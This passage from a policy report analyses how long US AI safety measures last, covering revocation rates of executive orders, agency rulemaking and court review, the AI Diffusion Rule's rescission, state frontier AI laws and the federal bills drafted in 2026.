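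Party politics cannot explain the difference in the last row of the table. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders whose results a later president cannot reverse, because the government has already sold the land, released the secret or built the wall, and 30% of the others. Perhaps this is because revoking an order achieves little once it has been carried out. Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, for example, but miles of it are still standing. Orders with irreversible results were in the majority until the early 1950s but have made up only about a fifth of the total since the Reagan administration.

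On these measures, Order 14110's chances of lasting were mixed. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, which should have helped. But its main power over companies came from a 1950 statute, and most of its text directed officials to begin work that a successor could stop. Its finished reports and standards were hard to undo, but companies had to report only as long as officials kept asking for information.

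Presidents also revoke orders to show supporters where they stand. Lowande and Poznansky argue that revocation does this whether or not it changes anything else. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once. His White House described them as obsolete or inactive, but the announcement drew news coverage for his campaign against regulation. Trump had a similar incentive to revoke Order 14110, since his party had promised to repeal it.

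### Recent presidents

Presidents have only recently begun revoking many of their predecessors' orders soon after taking office. In the Schar School's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017), James Pfiffner and Josh Lee counted how many inherited orders new presidents reversed in their first 30 days. Nine presidents reversed three or fewer, and Obama reversed the most, eight. The table adds first-year figures from Thrower's later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, and counts for the two most recent changes of party.

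| New president | Orders of the previous president revoked | Period |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 25 | First year |
| Obama, 2009 | 9 | First year |
| Trump, 2017 | 11 | First year |
| Biden, 2021 | About 30 | First 30 days |
| Trump, 2025 | 67 | First day |

The table understates the change because the periods get shorter as the numbers rise. By January 2025, 72 of the 220 orders (33%) from Trump's first term had been revoked. The 41% figure for Biden's orders counts only those revoked by Order 14148. Trump revoked others separately, including one on forests the same day and another batch in March.

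Raw counts can still mislead in both directions. Trump's 220 orders include annual pay adjustments and the closing of federal offices on Christmas Eve. A closure order doesn't need to be revoked once the day has passed, so counting routine orders like these makes the revocation rate look lower than it is for serious policy.

Other revocations involve little policy disagreement. Six of the 67 Biden orders only set out who would run a department or office if its leaders were absent. Trump also revoked some of his own first-term orders, such as his first travel ban, which he replaced within six weeks. Lowande and Poznansky found that, historically, presidents from the signer's own party made most revocations, and that the president who signed the order later revoked it in 29% of cases.

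A count of revocations also leaves out orders that presidents changed or ignored. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31%, amending 21% and superseding 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Fewer than 1% of the amendments came close to rewriting an order. Obama's order to close Guantánamo would count as surviving for as long as it remained formally in effect, even if the prison stayed open.

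Trump signed two orders devoted to AI in his first term, one on American leadership in 2019 and one on the government's own use of AI in 2020, and Biden revoked neither. Trump revoked both of Biden's major AI orders within about six months of returning to office. A change of party made revocation possible in all four cases, but the new president's opinion of each order's contents seems to have determined whether he revoked it.

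Even orders that have lasted for decades can be revoked. Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment. According to Brookings' *An executive order explainer*, it stayed in force under every later president, including Trump in his first term, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. When a party's priorities change, a president can revoke an order he previously left in place.

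The historical average of 11% is probably too low for a prominent AI safety order. It includes many orders that no opponent cared about, and it comes mostly from decades when new presidents revoked far fewer orders. The 41% figure may be closer, though it comes from one unusually aggressive transition.

### How long might an order last?

A simple calculation shows what such rates mean over time. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the presidency changes party at half of all inaugurations. A new president from the other party revokes the order with probability 0.6, and otherwise the probability is 0.1. The chance that the order survives one inauguration is:

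1 − (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.65

If an order has a 0.65 chance of surviving each inauguration, independent of the others, its chance of surviving two is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, and its chance of surviving three is about 0.27. The next table shows the results for other inputs.

| Type of order | Chance of party change | Revocation after a change | Revocation otherwise | Survives one inauguration | Survives two |
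|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Same order, unpopular government | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Other party has promised repeal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Revoked at the rate of Biden's orders in 2025 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Both parties broadly accept it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Close to the average since 1937 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

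When the other party has promised repeal, an order's survival depends almost entirely on the next election. Better drafting would hardly help, but winning some support in that party would help far more because it could move the order from the third row toward the fifth.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, and the true chance of surviving two inaugurations could be higher. Suppose half of all orders are controversial, with a 0.4 chance of surviving each inauguration, and half are not, with a 0.9 chance. The average chance of surviving one inauguration is still 0.65, but the average chance of surviving two is (0.16 + 0.81) ÷ 2, or about 0.49, because the orders that survive the first are mostly uncontroversial. An order that has survived once then has about a 0.75 chance of surviving again.

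The calculation also treats every change of party as a threat to an order. But if a Republican president leaves a Democrat's order in place and a Democrat then wins, the second change probably makes the order safer.

Assuming independence is more dangerous when a strategy relies on several orders. If five orders each had an independent 35% chance of revocation, the chance of losing all five at one inauguration would be about 0.5%. But a president can revoke dozens together, as Reagan did in 1986 and Trump did in 2025. If the new president opposes the whole program, five orders may offer little more security than one.

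### The effect before any revocation

An order can lose some of its force while it is still in effect. Suppose a company is considering a compliance system that costs $8 million and would save it $10 million in penalties and delays if a new duty lasts. If the duty has a 0.65 chance of surviving, and the system is worthless without it, the expected saving is $6.5 million, so the company does better to wait. The expected saving would cover the cost only if the chance of survival were at least 0.8.

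Waiting to comply can then make revocation more likely. Companies that have already paid for compliance may want to keep a rule, if only because repeal would help competitors who spent nothing. If most companies wait, a new president can revoke the rule without upsetting many of them.

The effect should be strongest for expensive, long-lasting investments such as secure data centers and specialist staff. It should be weak for inexpensive duties such as the quarterly reports that Commerce proposed, because a developer of frontier models would have gained little by waiting.

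The events of 2024 are a poor test of how companies respond to an expected repeal. Developers had clear warning once the Republican platform promised repeal in July, but neither of the rules that would have bound them was final, so they had little compulsory spending to postpone. OpenAI and Anthropic still signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute a month later, but this does not show that they expected the order to last, because the agreements cost little and offered other benefits, such as government expertise.

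Agencies' public actions that year do not suggest that officials slowed down. After the platform appeared, NIST published its two companion documents on time, Commerce proposed the reporting rule, and OMB issued its memorandum on buying AI. This looks more like the behavior Feinstein and Nou found among departing appointees, who hurry to secure their policies while they can. Companies that expect a reversal have reason to wait, however, and a rule on private developers requires action from them as well as from officials.

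## Agency rules and the courts

A finished agency rule gives companies less reason to wait than an executive order does, because a new president cannot cancel it with a signature and courts can review its repeal. That protection has large gaps, and several of them left the AI Diffusion Rule unprotected. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last week to control exports of advanced chips and AI models.

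### How agencies make and repeal rules

An agency can issue a binding rule only if a statute gives it the power to do so. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites anyone to comment in writing, often for 30 to 60 days. It must consider the comments and answer the significant ones. It then publishes the final rule with an explanation, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

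The Act defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing a rule, so an agency must go through these steps again to repeal one. The same is true after a president revokes the order behind a rule, although lawyers were cautious about this at first. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) called it unclear whether the end of Order 14110 affected rules already issued, such as the Diffusion Rule and a health department rule on the transparency of algorithms in medical software. The Diffusion Rule remained in the federal regulations for another 22 months.

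People harmed by a rule or its repeal can usually sue. A court will set aside an action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", that goes beyond the statute, or that skips a required step. Judges look at the evidence the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply better reasons later. Companies can challenge a new safety rule in the same way. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule for AI developers, a judge could have decided independently whether the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed it.

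### What courts demand of a reversal

The leading case on repealing agency rules, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), concerned car safety. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to protect their occupants automatically, with either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. Under Reagan, the department rescinded the requirement before it took effect. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost all their cars, and the department reasoned that drivers would detach them.

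Insurance companies sued and won. The Supreme Court held that a rescission must meet the same standard as a new rule. All nine justices agreed that the department had acted arbitrarily, because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that a change of administration was a "perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its programs. The department issued a new version of the requirement in 1984.

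In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an agency changing its policy need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated single swear words on live television for years, then begun to treat them as violations. Under the ruling, an agency only has to acknowledge that it is changing course, stay within the statute and give good reasons. It owes a fuller explanation when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

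The first Trump administration failed to meet these requirements in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020). In 2017 the department decided to end a program that shielded from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children and let them work, because the attorney general considered the program illegal. The Court, again by five to four, found that the department had ignored the obvious alternative of keeping the protection from deportation and dropping the benefits, and had failed to weigh how far people had built their lives around the program. The majority refused to consider a fuller explanation the department gave nine months later. Nobody in the case disputed that the department could end the program, but the program was still running when Trump left office in January 2021.

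That program began as a memorandum, without public comment, so even guidance can gain some protection once people depend on it.

Under these cases, a new administration could still have repealed a final rule requiring reports from AI developers because it was too costly. Officials would have had to address the earlier findings about dangerous models, consider milder options such as a higher threshold, and weigh what companies had already spent on compliance. A competent agency could do all of this within a year or two, so the cases protect a rule mainly against hasty repeal.

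### Gaps in the protection

Congress can cancel a recent agency rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send every new rule to both houses, which then have a limited period to disapprove it by simple majorities. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, but the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. If an agency issues a rule near the end of a congressional session, the period starts again in the next one. A new Congress and a new president of the same party can therefore cancel rules that the previous administration issued in its final months. In 2017, Congress and President Trump cancelled more than a dozen Obama administration rules this way.

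In 2025 the window reached back to roughly the start of August 2024. Commerce proposed the reporting rule in September 2024, so even if it had finished the rule before the inauguration, the Republican Congress could have cancelled it in early 2025. Cancellation would also have been harder to reverse than abandonment. A later administration can revive an unfinished proposal, but after a disapproval an agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law. A president who wants a rule to survive a change of party needs to complete it by about the spring of an election year.

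Unfinished proposals like the reporting rule have almost no protection, and incoming presidents routinely freeze them on their first day.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not require notice and comment for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Congress gave a broader exemption to export controls, the government's main tool for regulating AI chips. Neither the Act's rulemaking procedures nor its sections on court review apply to functions under the 2018 export control law (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). This leaves challengers with narrower claims, such as that Commerce violated the Constitution.

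Commerce can therefore impose or drop an export rule quickly. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. It suspended this Affiliates Rule less than two months later because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 and cited the exemption as the reason for not seeking comments first.

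An agency can also leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. The Court left open challenges to general policies so extreme that they amount to abandoning the agency's statutory duties, but such challenges rarely succeed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025. It required licenses worldwide for exports of advanced AI chips and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were largely exempt, a middle group could expect approval up to certain limits, and China and other rivals could expect refusal. The rule also placed the first export controls on model weights, covering certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the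 rule.

On 13 May, two days before that deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. Commerce wrote that it had "announced" the rescission in the web version of the release, but used "initiated" in the PDF. It issued no new regulation with either version.

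Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. Commerce argued that it was not a rule, since the department had only begun a process that would end in a formal rescission and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement in the meantime.

GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) accepted the first argument about the planned rescission but rejected both arguments about the refusal to enforce. It found that the refusal was final, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or called it a draft, and that it went beyond setting priorities. GAO contrasted the refusal with a pause in penalties for late student loan payments, during which borrowers still owed the money, whereas Commerce had in practice removed the duty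 to obtain a license. GAO therefore concluded that the announcement was a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force a year after Commerce had declared it finished. Commerce nevertheless kept its policy of not enforcing the rule. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, and most courts have read the Congressional Review Act as barring lawsuits over an agency's failure to submit a rule to Congress.

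Exporters faced a rule that was valid but unenforced. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to penalize an export violation, so a company that relied on the press release could not be sure that a later administration would honor it. The Diffusion Rule had also moved an older license requirement, on chips for Chinese companies, to a different part of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that some exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too, and that Commerce told them it had not.

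Formal rescission took eighteen months, although the export control law allowed Commerce to act without asking for comments first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rescission came on 19 November 2026 in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication and allowed 60 days for comments afterwards.

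| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Replacement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chip exports need a license | Worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country's tier | China and other countries that were subject to chip controls before 2025, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |
| Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad | Limited indirectly, through controls on where chips could go | License needed for chips in any data center that gives such companies a significant amount of computing power |
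| Model weights | License needed for the most advanced closed models | No control |
| Enforcement | Never | From publication, with 90 days for existing data centers to obtain a license |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, a small data center by current standards. The replacement rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule on this point and looser on most others. Commerce had already relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China in January 2026, moving from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

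For AI safety, the most important loss was the control on model weights. It was the only part of the Diffusion Rule that applied to finished AI models, and the replacement has no equivalent control.

The Diffusion Rule lasted far longer on paper than Order 14110, but no company ever had to obey it. One day after the Diffusion Rule, BIS published another rule, which required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The same outgoing officials wrote it, and it had the same legal protection. Trump's officials kept it in force and tightened it in November 2026. The new administration's opinion of each policy most likely explains the difference, as with Biden's two AI orders.

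### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Commerce is an ordinary department, and the White House can direct its rulemaking closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Congress had tried to make some other regulators more independent of the White House by setting them up as bipartisan commissions whose members a president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". That arrangement rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that the Supreme Court overruled on 29 June 2026.

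Trump had dismissed dozens of such officials in his second term, including Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC, and the Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone else who exercises it. The FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies.

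A president can probably also dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions for any reason, although the Court ruled only on the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts did not list bodies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission among the exceptions. In a separate case, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept Federal Reserve governors protected from such dismissal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The justices did not decide whether the ruling extends to specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, or to officials below the top of an agency.

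The ruling would almost certainly apply to a future AI commission that licensed frontier models or fined their developers. A body that only tested models and published the results might have a better claim to members protected from removal, because the Court tied executive power to action against private parties. But it could not make developers cooperate.

Independence never guaranteed stable policy. The FCC was an independent commission when it reversed the policy at issue in *FCC v. Fox*. The old protection against removal did slow a new president down, because members served fixed, overlapping terms. A president can now replace the majority as fast as the Senate confirms new members, though the new majority must still follow the Administrative Procedure Act to repeal a rule.

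Congress can still use procedure to slow such changes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules on how agencies make decisions, and suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote requirement would give the minority a veto over repeal, unless the president had left its seats empty. It would also give the minority a veto over new rules, which is a serious drawback in a field where the risks change every few months. A quorum requirement would let a president who wants an agency to do nothing stop it from acting by dismissing enough members. After Trump removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of that year.

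### What a rule adds in practice

The clearest benefit of a rule is that it takes time to repeal. If repeal takes two years, the rule covers half of a hostile president's four-year term, provided officials keep enforcing it. Two years is long enough for several generations of frontier AI models. But rules also take a long time to make, as Commerce's unfinished proposals showed.

A rule also creates a public record. The agency must set out its evidence and answer its critics, and a later administration that wants to repeal the rule must publicly address that evidence. Trump did not have to address any findings about dangerous models when he revoked Order 14110. The record is less useful when the supporting material is classified or when the agency takes comments only after the rule is in force.

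Finally, people outside government can sue over a rule's repeal, but only if the repeal injures them in a way that courts recognize. Insurers could sue over the repeal of a car safety rule because they would have paid for the injuries. Commerce's reporting rule would have given information only to the government, in confidence. Its repeal would have raised a risk for everyone, and federal courts usually reject lawsuits over injuries that the whole public shares equally. The companies that the rule burdened would have had the clearest right to sue, but no reason to defend the rule. A statute that made developers publish their test results would probably give outsiders a stronger basis to sue, since the Supreme Court has let voters sue for information that a law required an organization to disclose.

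## Legislation and the ways it can fail

Congress could give outsiders a right to sue over AI safety, and it could set up a testing body that no commerce secretary could close. By December 2026 it had passed no such law for frontier models, although members had published several serious drafts. A statute is hard to repeal, but a president who dislikes one can often weaken it without getting Congress to amend it.

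### What protects a statute

To repeal a law, its opponents have to pass another one. They need a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate, because a minority can otherwise use the filibuster to block a final vote. The law's supporters have to block the repeal at only one of these steps. Forty-one senators can save a law even when the other party holds the White House and both chambers. If the president wants to keep the law, 34 senators are enough, because Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

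The filibuster is the weakest of these protections. It comes from the Senate's own rules, which a majority can change, and it does not apply to certain budget bills. Fifty-one senators could use such a bill to cut funding for an AI testing body, but they could not easily use one to repeal a developer's duty to report accidents, because the Senate's rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget.

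The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, survived a determined attempt at repeal in 2017. Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, and they had promised repeal for seven years. They used the budget procedure to avoid a filibuster. The House passed its bill by 217 votes to 213, but the last attempt in the Senate failed by 49 to 51. Millions of people had gained insurance through the law by then, and hospitals and some Republican governors opposed repeal. That December the same Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, which removed one of the law's enforcement tools but left most of the law in place.

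A law on frontier models would have few natural defenders apart from any auditors it required companies to hire, because nobody can point to a disaster that a safety test prevented.

Congress can also legislate over a president's veto, as it did with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, one of the few federal statutes on AI and the basis for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The act was part of the annual defense bill, which Trump vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. The members who voted to override wanted the defense bill, and few would have defied a president over the AI provisions alone.

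### How long laws last

Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) examined how soon Congress amends major laws. It found that political conditions at passage still mattered years later, and that laws passed under divided government were more likely to be amended. Thrower found the reverse for executive orders. Perhaps this is because a president who faces a hostile Congress writes a modest order, while a divided Congress passes a compromise that both parties hope to revise.

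Amendment can strengthen a law, so it is a poor measure of failure. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined whether federal domestic programs continued to exist, using every one established between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to end or shrink when the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they were created. *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (Ragusa, 2010) examined repeals of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006. These repeals are the closest equivalent to a president's revocation of an order.

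These studies count different events, so comparing their results with the 11% average for executive orders wouldn't show how much safer a statute is. The finding on party balance is the most useful for AI policy. A safety law passed with only one party's votes is in more danger when that party loses Congress, so gaining a few votes from the other side may justify some concessions in the text.

### The TikTok law

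In April 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok, or lose access to the US market. The House passed the measure by 360 to 58, and the Senate passed the package containing it by 79 to 18. App stores and hosting companies that continued to serve TikTok after 19 January 2025 would owe up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for its roughly 170 million American users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

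TikTok went offline for about half a day. On 20 January, the day Trump revoked Order 14110, he signed another order telling the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump never certified this. He postponed enforcement four more times, ultimately until 23 January 2026. The total delay was about a year, four times the maximum Congress had allowed.

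Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores in February 2025, after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, assured them in writing that they had broken no law. In later letters she said the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. She argued that the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs allowed him to put off a shutdown. No court ruled on that argument. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, judges presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, and the companies that benefited had no reason to challenge it.

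The law did eventually produce a sale. In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture led by Oracle and other investors, and kept a stake just under the legal limit of 20%. The new company licensed ByteDance's recommendation algorithm, although the law barred cooperation with ByteDance on operating one. Congress had let the president decide whether a sale met the law's conditions, and Trump had already decided that this one did.

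A future law on frontier models could fail in much the same way. It would regulate a few companies with popular products, and the executive branch might be its only enforcer. TikTok had the unusual advantage of a president who wanted to save it and credited it with helping him win young voters. But leading AI developers also have hundreds of millions of users, and a president could say that almost any restriction on them endangers national security in the race with China.

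### Money, expiry dates and discretion

A president can also withhold the money needed to carry out a law. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel spending may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In late August 2025 Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so close to the end of the budget year that the money would expire before the 45 days were over. The Supreme Court let him withhold $4 billion of it while a lawsuit continued. A president could easily defund a small testing body this way, and its staff would probably leave long before a lawsuit ended.

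Congress often underfunds its own laws. It usually authorizes spending in one statute and provides the money in another, and the two amounts can differ widely. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress provided about $9 billion.

Other laws expire unless Congress renews them. Most powers in the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for the order's reporting requirement, are temporary, and Congress has renewed the Act more than fifty times since 1950. The renewal in force when Biden signed Order 14110 lasted until 30 September 2025. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule, the power behind it would have come up for renewal eight months after Trump returned to office. A president who wants to use the Act for AI again can do so only if Congress has kept those powers in force.

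A law can lapse even when most members of Congress support it. A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks expired for six weeks during a government shutdown in autumn 2025. One draft AI bill would extend the law to 2035.

Discretion is harder to spot in a bill than an expiry date. If a statute provides that an official "may" set a safety standard, the official can legally choose not to. If it provides that the official "shall" set one within 180 days, outsiders can ask a court to order action, although agencies often miss such deadlines and judges usually give them more time. Much of the difference between the AI bills now before Congress is in which powers officials would have to use.

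### State laws and the order against them

States can keep a safety duty in force after the federal government drops it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Order 14110 used, and its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

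SB 53 replaces only part of what the federal government lost. California learns about accidents and published plans, but it does not receive the advance notice of training runs that Commerce had proposed to collect.

New York weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, bringing the text closer to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Developers' duties under the law begin in January 2027 and include reporting incidents within 72 hours.

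Trump tried to stop state AI laws on 11 December 2025 with Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used indirect means. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. States on the list risked losing part of their share of a $42 billion federal broadband program. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

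The order has had little visible effect on state frontier AI laws. Illinois enacted one in 2026, after Trump had signed the order, joining California and New York. In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, described all three states as having enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Republican states were also active. In September, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The order may still have discouraged legislators elsewhere from proposing bills, but that would be hard to detect.

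Congress is a greater threat to state AI laws than the president because it can override them with a single clause in a bill, though it has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that members were still divided by party that month over whether federal rules should displace state ones.

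### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act also reaches American developers, because it applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU. It became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Rules on AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending, were due to take effect in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and businesses and several governments complained about the cost. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the EU then postponed those rules to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

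The duties on the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, as originally scheduled. Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

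The EU had to pass a new law to postpone its rules, which required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. That process was slower and more public than a president's order to stop enforcement, and the new law left in place the parts of the Act that matter most for frontier models. But the postponement shows that a legislature can back away from its own rules just before a deadline, particularly if officials have not prepared the standards that compliance depends on.

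State and European laws share a common core. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, finds signs of an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. A developer that already has to do this under California and EU law gains little by avoiding it at the federal level. But state and European governments cannot demand classified tests or use US intelligence about a threat.

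### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have established CAISI, the government's AI testing body, in law for the first time. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, lists $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, ten times the maximum Congress allowed for its predecessor in 2024. The draft would also have let CAISI charge fees to developers and auditors and pay experts above the normal civil service scale.

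A statute of this kind would prevent a commerce secretary from closing CAISI or rewriting the duties the statute gives it. It would offer less protection against political control, because the secretary would still appoint the director. Fees would make CAISI less dependent on annual budgets but more dependent on the companies it examines.

The June draft's duties for developers resembled California's. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days or 24 hours, and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would have given developers a three-year override of state laws aimed at AI model development. It would not have affected general laws or rules on how people use AI.

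The plan satisfied few people. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The plan was also hard to reconcile with White House policy. According to the IAPP's *A view from DC*, the administration had said less than three months earlier that Congress must not create any new federal body to write AI rules.

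Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went further. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would write binding minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defined a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident would cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The incident had to involve help with weapons, crimes such as cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

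The procedure for suspending a model is the most carefully designed part of the July bill:

- An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.
- The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. It expires after 45 days.
- A final order needs a full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
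- The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Under the July bill, no other federal official could have restricted a model on these grounds by any other route. This would have ruled out a repeat of the June 2026 letter that took two of Anthropic's models offline, at least if the government's reason was imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore have given the president powers to stop a dangerous model while limiting the president's ability to punish a company. It would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on the subjects it covered.

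By early December Trahan had revised the bill and dropped its override of stronger state laws. Obernolte did not sponsor the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking. Two other proposals had also appeared. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a full draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a Targeted News Service notice.

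*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three December texts. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table adds the June draft.

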